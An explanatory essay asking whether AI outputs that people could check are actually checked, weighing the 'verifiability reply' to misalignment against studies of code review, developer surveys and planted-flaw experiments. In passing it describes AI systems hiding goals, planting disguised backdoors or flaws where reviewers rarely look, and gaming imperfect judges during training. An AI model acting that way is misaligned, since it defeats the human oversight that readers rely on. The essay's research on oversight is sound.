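# How often people check AI outputs that can be checked

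## The difference between checkable and checked

AI systems now write software, mathematical proofs, legal briefs, research summaries and forecasts. Someone who knows the subject could check much of this output. An engineer can read and run the code, a mathematician can follow the proof line by line, a lawyer can look up the cases a brief cites, and anyone can compare a forecast with what later happened.

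An output is checkable (or verifiable) if a check of this sort exists and a competent person could carry it out. It is checked (or verified) once somebody has carried out the check well enough that they would have caught an error that mattered. People easily assume that a checkable output has been checked, and this assumption does the most damage in one argument about whether advanced AI is safe to use.

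### The verifiability reply

Researchers in AI safety worry, among other things, about misalignment: a system might pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and might hide them. One answer is to keep the system in an advisory role. Nobody then has to establish that its goals are trustworthy, because people can inspect what it produces and throw away whatever is bad. This is the verifiability reply. Step by step, it runs:

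1. The AI only advises. It produces text, code, proofs or plans, and people decide what to do with them.
2. People can check what it produces.
3. People do check it.
4. So they catch errors, and signs of bad intent, before either does harm.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early, related argument in a 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. The passage is available as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to take it, change the settings or ignore it. He called such a system a tool, whereas an agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. He also relied on the idea that a tool wants nothing and so has no reason to trick anyone.

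The verifiability reply is appealing largely because it doesn't depend on that last thought. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike defended OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. Leike wrote that the model need not be fully aligned for this, since researchers have to mistrust its work anyway and "discard it if we can’t rigorously evaluate it". In *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* (2023), Eric Drexler applied the same idea to several systems. Some generate many competing plans, separate critics help people choose among them, and others carry out the chosen steps under a budget and a schedule. Most plans are discarded, and a poor explanation is a good reason to discard one.

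Premise 2 concerns outputs and methods, so one can often settle it by describing how the check would be done. Premise 3 concerns what people do on a working day, with the time and patience they have, so only counting can settle it. For example, any diner can check a restaurant bill against the menu, but we would have to count to find out how many do. Leike's sentence is a rule rather than a prediction, but such a rule protects only the people who follow it.

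### Is checking easier than producing?

Most of the published debate is about premise 2, and it turns on a slogan: evaluation is easier than generation.

Leike's case for the slogan starts in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. The mathematician John D. Cook gives a standard example in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook is content to use an unreliable AI when checking is that much easier than solving.

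Leike then gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play at that level. Shoppers compare phones they could not build, and employers judge staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that had separate committees review the same submissions. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers, three hours each), yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% of decisions to accept a paper rated for a talk or a spotlight.

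Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on about 62% of them. Agreement is also a poor measure of how well committees catch errors, since two committees can agree on a paper because both missed the same flaw.

Leike lists exceptions too. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Nutritional supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, because a buyer would need a laboratory to find out. An AI output designed to deceive may also be much harder to judge than an honest one. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Leike also doubts that the slogan holds for code that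 a reviewer is afraid to run, because rewriting the code from scratch could be less work than finding the flaw hidden in it.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, describes tasks that are easier to check than to do, tasks that are about equally hard to check and to do, and tasks that are harder to check. Sudoku is hard to solve but trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing program often takes about as much work as writing one. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. A novel diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test on a population.

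Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem, and a good set of tests can show whether code works without anyone having to read it. He also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, AI will tend to be strongest at tasks that are easy to check, and its output will be hardest to check in the areas where training corrected it least.

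John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, rejects the optimistic picture almost entirely. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he contrasts his views with those of Paul Christiano, a researcher associated with the slogan. Wentworth argues that a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, the water bottle or the refrigerator, would usually turn out, if researched in depth, to have a flaw that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Because the buyer did not know what to look at, the flaw did not affect the purchase, and the manufacturer had no reason to remove it. Wentworth expects alignment work delegated to AI to have similarly important flaws that the people delegating it do not notice.

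The discussion beneath Wentworth's essay extends the point to code and biology papers. Suppose a client hires a contractor to write part of an app and gets back a large chunk of C code. Tools exist that can prove the code does what the client wants and has no security holes, but the client must first state in a formal language what the code should do, which can take as much work as writing it. With a biology paper, a reader can look for signs of manipulated statistics but often cannot tell from the paper alone whether its result is true.

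Other participants object that Wentworth has changed the subject. Shoppers spend a tiny fraction of the effort needed to find a refrigerator's faults and still get a decent one, but that does not make refrigerators easier to build than to inspect. People who delegate can also choose tasks that are easy to check and send back anything they cannot follow.

The objection is sound as a defence of the slogan, but it does much less to support the verifiability reply. Checking can take a hundredth of the effort of producing the work and still take more effort than anyone will make. For the reply to hold, people must make the effort to check, and the check must catch what is wrong. Wentworth's household goods are examples of things that people could inspect but don't, or inspect without seeing the fault. Read that way, they bear more on premise 3 than on premise 2.

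Part of the disagreement also comes from confusing two tasks. Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually quick. Establishing that there are no flaws means ruling out every place where one could be, and a person who receives an AI's work without comments faces this larger task. Pointing out flaws for people therefore helps them a good deal. Leike cites an experiment at OpenAI in which a model's written criticisms led people to find 50% more flaws than they found unaided, though this figure doesn't measure how many flaws remained.

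Selection makes the problem worse. One comment under *A minimal viable product for alignment* observes that choosing research because it looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) quantifies a mild version, in which selection still improves quality. A system writes many candidate answers, and an imperfect judge, whose scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, picks the one it scores highest. On average, this achieves a fraction ρ of the improvement that a perfect judge would achieve. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and ρ at 0.5, the fraction was 50.2%. The severe version appears when developers train a system against a fixed judge. The paper cites 2023 work by Gao and colleagues in which the judge's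 scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) is more optimistic about current models than his 2022 essay, partly because researchers "can still read and understand their outputs". He calls alignment unsolved for models whose work people can no longer follow. He also reports little progress on tasks that are hard and fuzzy (without a clear test of success), although his team at Anthropic worked on them for much of 2025.

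### Four levels

"Can people check it?" hides several questions, and it helps to separate four levels that an output may reach.

An output is *checkable in principle* if some procedure would settle whether it is right. Wei's diet qualifies, given enough volunteers and years. So does a drug designed by an AI that cannot explain why the drug works, although a trial might miss a side effect that takes decades to appear.

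It is *checkable at an affordable cost* if somebody with a reason to check could pay for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write the cost of checking a task as

c = w × t / S

where w is the value of the expert's time, t is how long the truth takes to show itself, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. The check is affordable if c is below B, the most that anyone would pay for it. The delay t runs from milliseconds for an error that a compiler reports to years for a venture-capital investment, and it counts as a cost because somebody has to answer for the output until the truth comes out. Experience cuts both ways: an expert sees problems sooner but charges more. The equation organises the costs and does not price any particular check. It does fit one pattern that Catalini and colleagues point to, which is that the first widely adopted AI products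 were chat, images and short pieces of code, all things that a user can judge in seconds.

In other cases, checking can be expensive. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven AI models write false or misleading news articles, and found that checking them with AI agents cost 3 to 169 times as much as producing them. The articles were false by design, so the range shows how large the cost gap can get rather than what is typical.

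Science has a similar problem. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to filter out much unreliable work, and that AI has removed much of that labour without comparably reducing the work of checking papers. Each reader who wants to know whether a paper's claims hold must repeat the work of identifying the claims, finding the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and judging whether the evidence supports the claims.

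Some outputs take less effort to check than others. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) scores tasks from 0 to 1 by how fully software can check the result. A new algorithm that comes with a test suite scores near the top, while product strategy and frontier research score near the bottom. Even for a task with a perfect score, a person still has to work out what to ask for.

An output is *examined* if someone looks at it. Coverage is the share of checkable outputs that are examined. An output is *verified* if the examination was good enough to have caught a relevant error, so a reviewer who corrects a program's layout has examined the program without verifying that it is secure. The detection rate is the chance that an examination catches an error that is present. A click on "approve" doesn't show whether the output was verified, only examined, or never opened.

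Premise 2 of the verifiability reply claims only that outputs are checkable, in principle or affordably. The conclusion needs them to be verified.

### Kinds of check

Different kinds of checks catch different problems. Reading is the most general kind, because a person can read anything, and it is the only check that can reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. How well it works depends entirely on the reader's knowledge and attention.

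Testing means running a program, or trying out a design, to see whether it works as intended. Tests are fast and repeatable, but they cover only the cases somebody included, so a program can pass every test and still fail on another input.

Machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee. Formalisation means translating a mathematical statement and its proof into code that a computer can check, and Lean is a widely used programming language and proof assistant for this. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules from the axioms and established results. A person must still read the formal statement to check that it means what the mathematician intended, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

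The last kind of check compares the output with the outcome, such as whether the forecast event happened or the patient recovered. No check is more convincing, but it comes late, often after people have acted on the advice. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was right to give the event a 70% chance.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* sets a demanding standard for a checker. It should be sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is true. Checking should take little effort compared with producing the work. The checker should also be robust, meaning that a system trained to get past it cannot learn to do so with false claims. Today, only formal domains have checkers that meet this standard: proof kernels (the small core programs that check each step of a formal proof), the execution of programs, and the rules of games. For everything else, people rely on human raters or other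 AI models, and a system trained hard enough to win their approval can fool either.

### How much error survives

A short formula connects coverage and detection to the errors that get through. Suppose a share e of outputs is wrong, people examine a share a of all outputs, and each examination of a wrong output catches the error with probability d. People reject what they catch and never reject a correct output by mistake. A wrong output then gets caught with probability ad, so wrong outputs that slip through make up e(1 − ad) of the original total, while accepted outputs of both sorts make up 1 − ead. Dividing one by the other gives the residual error, the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong:

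residual error = e(1 − ad) / (1 − ead)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong (e = 10%). People examine half of the outputs (a = 50%), including 50 of the wrong ones. They catch and reject 20 of those 50 (d = 40%). That leaves 80 errors among 980 accepted outputs, so the 500 examinations lower the error rate from 10% to 8.2%.

The formula depends only on the product of coverage and detection, so doubling either has the same effect. Checking every output with 40% detection leaves 6.25% of accepted outputs wrong, as does checking half of them with 80% detection. Reducing the residual error to 1% from the same starting point requires a product of about 0.91. Coverage and detection must each be at least that high, so it isn't enough to check a small sample carefully or skim every output.

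False alarms make the result slightly worse. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of discovery by AI, describes a checker by how often it accepts valid candidates and how often it accepts invalid ones. If the reviewers in the example also rejected 10% of the correct outputs they examined, they would discard 45 of them, and errors would make up 8.6% of the remaining outputs.

Multiplying a by d is valid only if the location of errors is independent of where people look. Reviewers will do better than the formula predicts if they know which outputs are risky, and worse if the system puts its errors where nobody looks.

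## Code review at a company where AI came to write most changes

Software is a good place to start counting how often people check AI outputs, because programmers routinely check each other's work and their tools record these checks. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which contains the proposed edits and a description of them. In code review, a colleague reads the pull request before the edits become part of the program.

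*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual review process. The author of a change, or an automatic tool, chooses one or more reviewers, who read the edits and comment on particular lines. The author replies or revises, and this continues until the reviewers accept the change or somebody closes it. After acceptance, someone merges the pull request, which makes the edits part of the program.

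Besides finding defects, code review spreads knowledge of the program around the team and gives more than one person a stake in the code. It grew out of code inspection, an older procedure with scheduled meetings and assigned roles, so most teams were already using a lighter check before AI arrived.

The records include who approved a change, when, and what they wrote, but not whether they read the change. Coverage in software is therefore fairly easy to measure, but the detection rate is not.

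### A target of twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not cap spending on AI tools, and by the end of the period AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests.

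Output per active developer did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. That alone doesn't show that AI was responsible, since the target put everyone under pressure at once and other things could have changed in the same year. Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues aligned their records by starting month and looked for a rise in output at that point. In a stricter version, they also compared developers with coworkers in the same calendar month to cancel out anything that affected the whole company, such as the target or a holiday.

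The method assumes that, without AI, output among the developers who adopted it would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' output. Their output was flat before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. The assumption would still fail for a developer who decided to work harder in the same month they started using AI.

Output barely changed when the target was introduced. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and was higher the more they used it. Together, these increases brought output to about 1.5 times its earlier level under the stricter comparison. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at the same time, and He and colleagues can't say how much of it AI caused.

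This staggered comparison covers output but not the decline in review. Automated reviewers (AI tools that comment on proposed changes) spread through the whole company around the time of the target, so there was no group without them to compare against. The review figures therefore only compare one company before and after, and cannot separate the effect of the volume of changes from the effect of the company's decisions about review.

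### Three times the changes, one and a half times the reviewers

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, because there were more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a written comment stayed near 50%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

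Because the number of pull requests was growing, these percentages don't show how much work people did. The table below converts them to approximate counts, based on 100 pull requests at the start and the 310 that the company later handled in the same length of time. It counts every human-reviewed pull request without a written comment as a silent approval.

| Pull requests with | Before (of 100) | After (of 310) |
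|---|---|---|
| a human-written comment | 39 | 65 |
| a silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed about 211 changes, up from 89, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had little extra time for written feedback and to have handled the added load by approving changes without comment. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so reviewers typically had more code to read in each one.

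He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of waiting times, the time within which nine out of ten changes got through. For changes that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all changes together, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because the company kept up by sending more and more changes around its human reviewers. Late in the period, it began approving some changes automatically.

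An approval without comments doesn't show how closely the reviewer read the change, or whether they read it at all. Some reviewers may have had nothing to add because an automated reviewer had already listed the small faults. A written comment is only slightly better evidence of careful reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), an analysis of how people review AI-written changes in public projects, reports that the median comment on a line of code was 11 words and that 24% had five words or fewer.

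He and colleagues tested whether reviewers were more lenient towards AI-written code by comparing pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. After the target came in, they drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Human review coverage therefore fell for everyone's changes as their number grew and the company automated, rather than because reviewers were more lenient towards AI.

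### Whether the code got worse

If lighter review had let many more bad changes through, people should have had to undo or repair more of them, so He and colleagues looked for increases in both.

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests at the company, and an individual developer's share of reverts did not rise when they started using AI. The researchers also measured how often a change's author opened a bug fix in the same repository (the store that holds a program's code) within seven days of merging the change. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes, but the same developers were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which has nothing to do with faulty code. The researchers estimated the difference between the two increases at 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero and suggests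 that developers were more active in general after AI-written changes, rather than especially occupied with fixing bugs.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, and people were looking at a smaller share of the code. The repair test misses fixes made after two weeks, by a different person, or in another repository. Neither measure would detect a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or code that will be hard to modify in three years. The changes labeled as AI-written may also have been safer to begin with. One figure points the other way: at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, while all pull requests had grown 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

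Even if review did get worse, such measures would probably change little. Suppose again that 10% of changes are wrong and that an examination catches an error 40% of the time. By the earlier formula, a fall in coverage from 89% to 68% then raises the residual error only from 6.7% to 7.5%, which is too small a change for a revert rate to show. The number of bad changes let through would grow much more, from about 6 in every 100 pull requests to about 23 in the 310 that replaced them. Most of that increase would have happened with coverage unchanged, because there are more pull requests. The error and detection rates here are invented, but they show how the number of faults can grow a lot while the percentage stays nearly stable.

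The reply that AI outputs can be verified also has to cover bad intent, and reverts are an even less reliable measure of deliberate flaws. A flaw that an AI system had planted and disguised would be among the least likely to be found and reverted.

The company may not be typical. It had many new repositories, where the gains from AI were largest, and a public target that counted only merged pull requests. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average. A company that required human approval for every change might have ended up with a longer review queue and the same coverage. Review policies vary widely. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a software-security foundation, and Debian, which produces a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request. The software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that code "must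 not be reviewed by humans".

### What developers say about their own checking

The most widely repeated figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), which surveyed 1,149 professional developers in October 2025. All of them had used AI at work in the past year. According to the report's headlines, 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

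Both numbers depend on how Sonar counted answers on a five-point agreement scale. The 96% is everybody except the 4% who "completely" agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, so it includes people who somewhat agreed. The 48% are those who completely agreed that they always check. A further 27% somewhat agreed, and only 14% disagreed. The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* said that nearly half of developers "don’t check AI-generated code", which wrongly implies that they never check, rather than that they don't always check.

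Sonar also sells code-checking tools. A chapter of the report presents its product SonarQube as the essential way to verify AI code, and Sonar advertises that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to suffer outages caused by such code. A finding that developers distrust AI and fail to check it helps Sonar sell these tools. The answers may still be true, but Sonar's interest in them is a reason to look for the same result in other sources.

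The developer site Stack Overflow asked a plainer question about trust in its 2025 survey. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. So distrust is common, but less widespread than the "96%" figure suggests.

The survey by Newman and colleagues is the better source on checking. They have no stake in Sonar's product, though three of the four work at Microsoft, which sells an AI coding assistant. In July and August 2026 they surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Of those who answered the question, 35% said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said less often.

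Sonar asked developers about checking their own AI-assisted code, while Newman and colleagues asked reviewers about other people's. Sonar's 48% is probably too high, because "I always check" is the respectable answer. Newman and colleagues' 35% could well be too low, because admitting to a hasty review is mildly embarrassing. On the other hand, only about 9% of the people they invited took part, and those with a grievance about review may have been keener to answer.

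In their other answers, the developers described the pressure that the company study could only infer from its records. More of them reported an increase than a decrease in changes too large to review comfortably (60% against 13%), pressure to review quickly (42% against 13%), and authors who could not explain their own change (49% against 26%). In an interview, one developer said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

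Another interviewee said reviewers used to go easier on colleagues whose code normally worked and save their attention for the rest. Now reviewers can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read, so a good track record is no longer much help in picking out risky changes.

The survey also had some encouraging results. Among developers who had used AI to help them review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% thought it had made it worse. 71% of respondents said their attention had moved towards design and intent. This could be a more benign explanation for the missing comments, since reviewers who leave small faults to a machine will write fewer comments themselves. But developers who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume than those who did not.

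### Unreviewed changes in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and review records, so researchers can study them without a company's permission. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the pull requests that did have a review, 59% had only AI reviewers, so a person reviewed about 16% of the whole set.

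Much of this depends on which projects are included. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare AI and human authors, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of those by people. Their counts imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the humans' changes. But about a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of human comments on people's work.

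Review coverage has also been rising. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced 2,860 projects over time (two of the researchers, Agarwal and Vasilescu, also worked on the company study). In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14%. The projects that skipped reviews did so selectively, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

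So open-source coverage rose during much of the period when the company's fell. A plausible reason is that volunteer maintainers have no output target and can leave a pull request waiting as long as they like.

The improvement depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. In the average project, the person who launched the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' merged pull requests. The author was the only person involved in 21.5% of human-written changes. If the person who launched the agent counts as the author, someone independent reviewed about 25% of agents' changes and 48% of humans'. If the agent counts as the author, the person who launched it counts as an independent reviewer, and the share of agents' changes with independent review rises to nearly two thirds.

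Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The launcher is the person the verifiability reply relies on, someone who asked for work and now decides whether to use it. But the launcher also wants the change merged, and teams ask for a second reader partly because people check work less strictly when they want it finished.

Some changes are merged without a second reader. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as people's. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes meant to make programs run faster. In projects that accept nearly all agent-written pull requests, 97% of the merged fixes by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had no third-party review. The person who launched the agent may have read the code before opening the pull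 request, which GitHub would not record, so at most 97% of these fixes were merged unread.

Reviews can also get lighter as coverage rises. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests over about seven months, mostly in the first half of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest, and the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The size of the agents' changes stayed about the same.

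This looks like automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output too little, but reviewers were right to relax if the agents' code was getting better. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues, who did not measure the code's quality, say they can't rule out that it improved. They also found that the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which they attribute mainly to a growing backlog. If they are right, these reviewers too were giving each change less scrutiny because there were so many, well before anyone at the company had reached the target.

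## Flaws that reviewers miss when they do read the code

Researchers can't measure the detection rate from review records. They need to know where the flaws are, so they plant some. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review a change with two known security flaws and counted how many reported them.

The change was 160 lines of Java that handled registration for an online service. Most participants were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told them to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, so they only had to read it.

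One flaw was that when a certain database command failed, the program copied the whole command into its error log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, where anyone with access to the log could read them. The other flaw was in how the program stored passwords. A well-built program keeps only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that should be impractical to reverse, but this one made its hashes with MD5, an old method that security specialists consider broken. Both kinds of flaw are common. Two security engineers who tried the task in advance, knowing it was about security, found both by reading the code.

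The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group got no special instructions. Another got a definition of a security vulnerability and a request to look for vulnerabilities. The other two got the same request plus a checklist. One group's checklist was general and had 22 items, while the other's had only the seven items that mattered for this change.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the MD5 flaw |
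|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues say that the request made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. For the two flaws combined, reviewers without instructions found 12% and the others found 54%, about four and a half times as much. The 3% for the log flaw is a single person, so the true rate could well be several times higher, though it is very unlikely to be close to 46%. That person worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about sensitive information in logs.

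The request contained no hint about logs or MD5, so it must have worked mainly by changing what people were looking for. The reviewers' explanations fit this. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the log flaw most often said they had concentrated on something other than security, such as readability. Those who missed the MD5 flaw most often said they didn't know enough, as did reviewers who had been looking for security problems and still missed it.

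Lack of knowledge also helps explain why the checklists had no measurable benefit. A checklist can remind a reviewer to look at the hashing method, but that doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is a good one, as one participant did. Some participants read the checklist only after finishing the review. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

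Suppose one change in ten contains a flaw of this sort and people review every change. With these detection rates, the earlier formula gives a flaw in 8.9% of accepted changes after ordinary review and 4.8% after review with security in mind, compared with 10% if people accepted everything unread. The fall in review coverage at the company described earlier therefore matters less for flaws like these, because an ordinary review would have missed most of them anyway.

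The participants may not have behaved as they would at work. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 didn't finish it, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than average. But they were reading unfamiliar code for a project that didn't exist, and would never have to deal with the consequences of a mistake.

### Flaws without a familiar pattern

An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that detection depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied programs that use external input without checking that it is safe. They gave 146 people about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, containing one of two flaws.

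For 80 of them, the flaw was SQL injection. The program pasted text from the user into a database command, and the database could run that text as part of the command. This is a standard textbook example, and many programmers know it from jokes. The other 66 people got code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative one. The two flaws have the same root cause and much the same remedy, but the unchecked number has no stock example for reviewers to recognise.

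Without any hint, 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, and 14 of the other 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The researchers then told reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection, and seven more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 of the 146 reviewers (41%) never found the flaw.

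Reviewers at work almost never get such a definite warning. The warning also misled some participants. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug in the code too, and eight of those who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Only about half of the participants found the ordinary bug, although most people think code review is for finding bugs.

Across the two experiments, reviewers without instructions detected from 3% to 65% of planted flaws, depending on the flaw, so quoting a single detection rate for code review makes little sense. The rate for deliberately hidden flaws is probably near the low end, since anyone hiding a flaw would avoid the patterns that reviewers know.

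The benefit of telling people to look for security problems matters more because they seem to do so rarely at work. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners, most of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what kinds of issue they focused on in reviews, nine mentioned security. After the survey raised the subject, 111 said that they always considered it. Actual review comments fit the first answer better. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned potential security flaws.

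### Whether people read AI-written code differently

The researchers wrote the code in both experiments, and the participants had no reason to think a machine had produced it. A reviewer who knows an AI wrote a change might be more suspicious of it, or might check it less carefully because of automation bias.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this with an eye tracker. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files, in up to ten minutes each. Some passages carried a label saying an AI tool had generated them, along with the prompt that had supposedly produced them, but people had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. Each passage appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others, so any difference in how people read it had to come from the label.

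The eye tracker recorded how long people's eyes rested on a passage and how far they jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. People looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written, and the difference grew with complexity. It was negligible for very short passages, about five seconds (33%) for a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. The length of the jumps did not change. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on supposedly AI-written code without reading it more thoroughly.

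The extra time is consistent with the company study by He and colleagues, where changes labelled as AI-written also took longer to get through review. The conclusion about thoroughness is less secure, because when someone reads a passage twice the same way, their eyes will make jumps of the same length, but they may well notice more the second time. Khojah and colleagues themselves cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which looking at faulty code for longer was associated with finding more bugs. They planted faults in their own files only to make the task realistic and did not count how many reviewers found them, so the experiment can't show whether the label improved detection.

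Participants may also have spent part of the extra time using the prompt. In interviews, 14 said they had used it in their review, and they sometimes looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to compare them. In most real projects, a reviewer doesn't see the prompt.

Twenty of the 32 said that the label had not changed how they reviewed. One said, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." The other 12 had looked for different things. People who trusted AI more tended to check the style of labelled code and worry less about its logic, while people who trusted it less focused on the logic. These shifts could matter more than a few extra seconds of reading, because asking reviewers to look for security problems in the 2022 experiment had a large effect on whether they found them.

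### People who write code with an AI's help

The first person to review AI-written code is often the programmer who asked for it. In a much-cited early experiment, Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant ran on an early OpenAI code model, now many generations out of date.

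Other experiments have not consistently reproduced the result. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Sandoval and colleagues found that students with AI help produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without it. Asare and colleagues found that access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was associated with more secure solutions to a harder problem and made no difference on an easier one.

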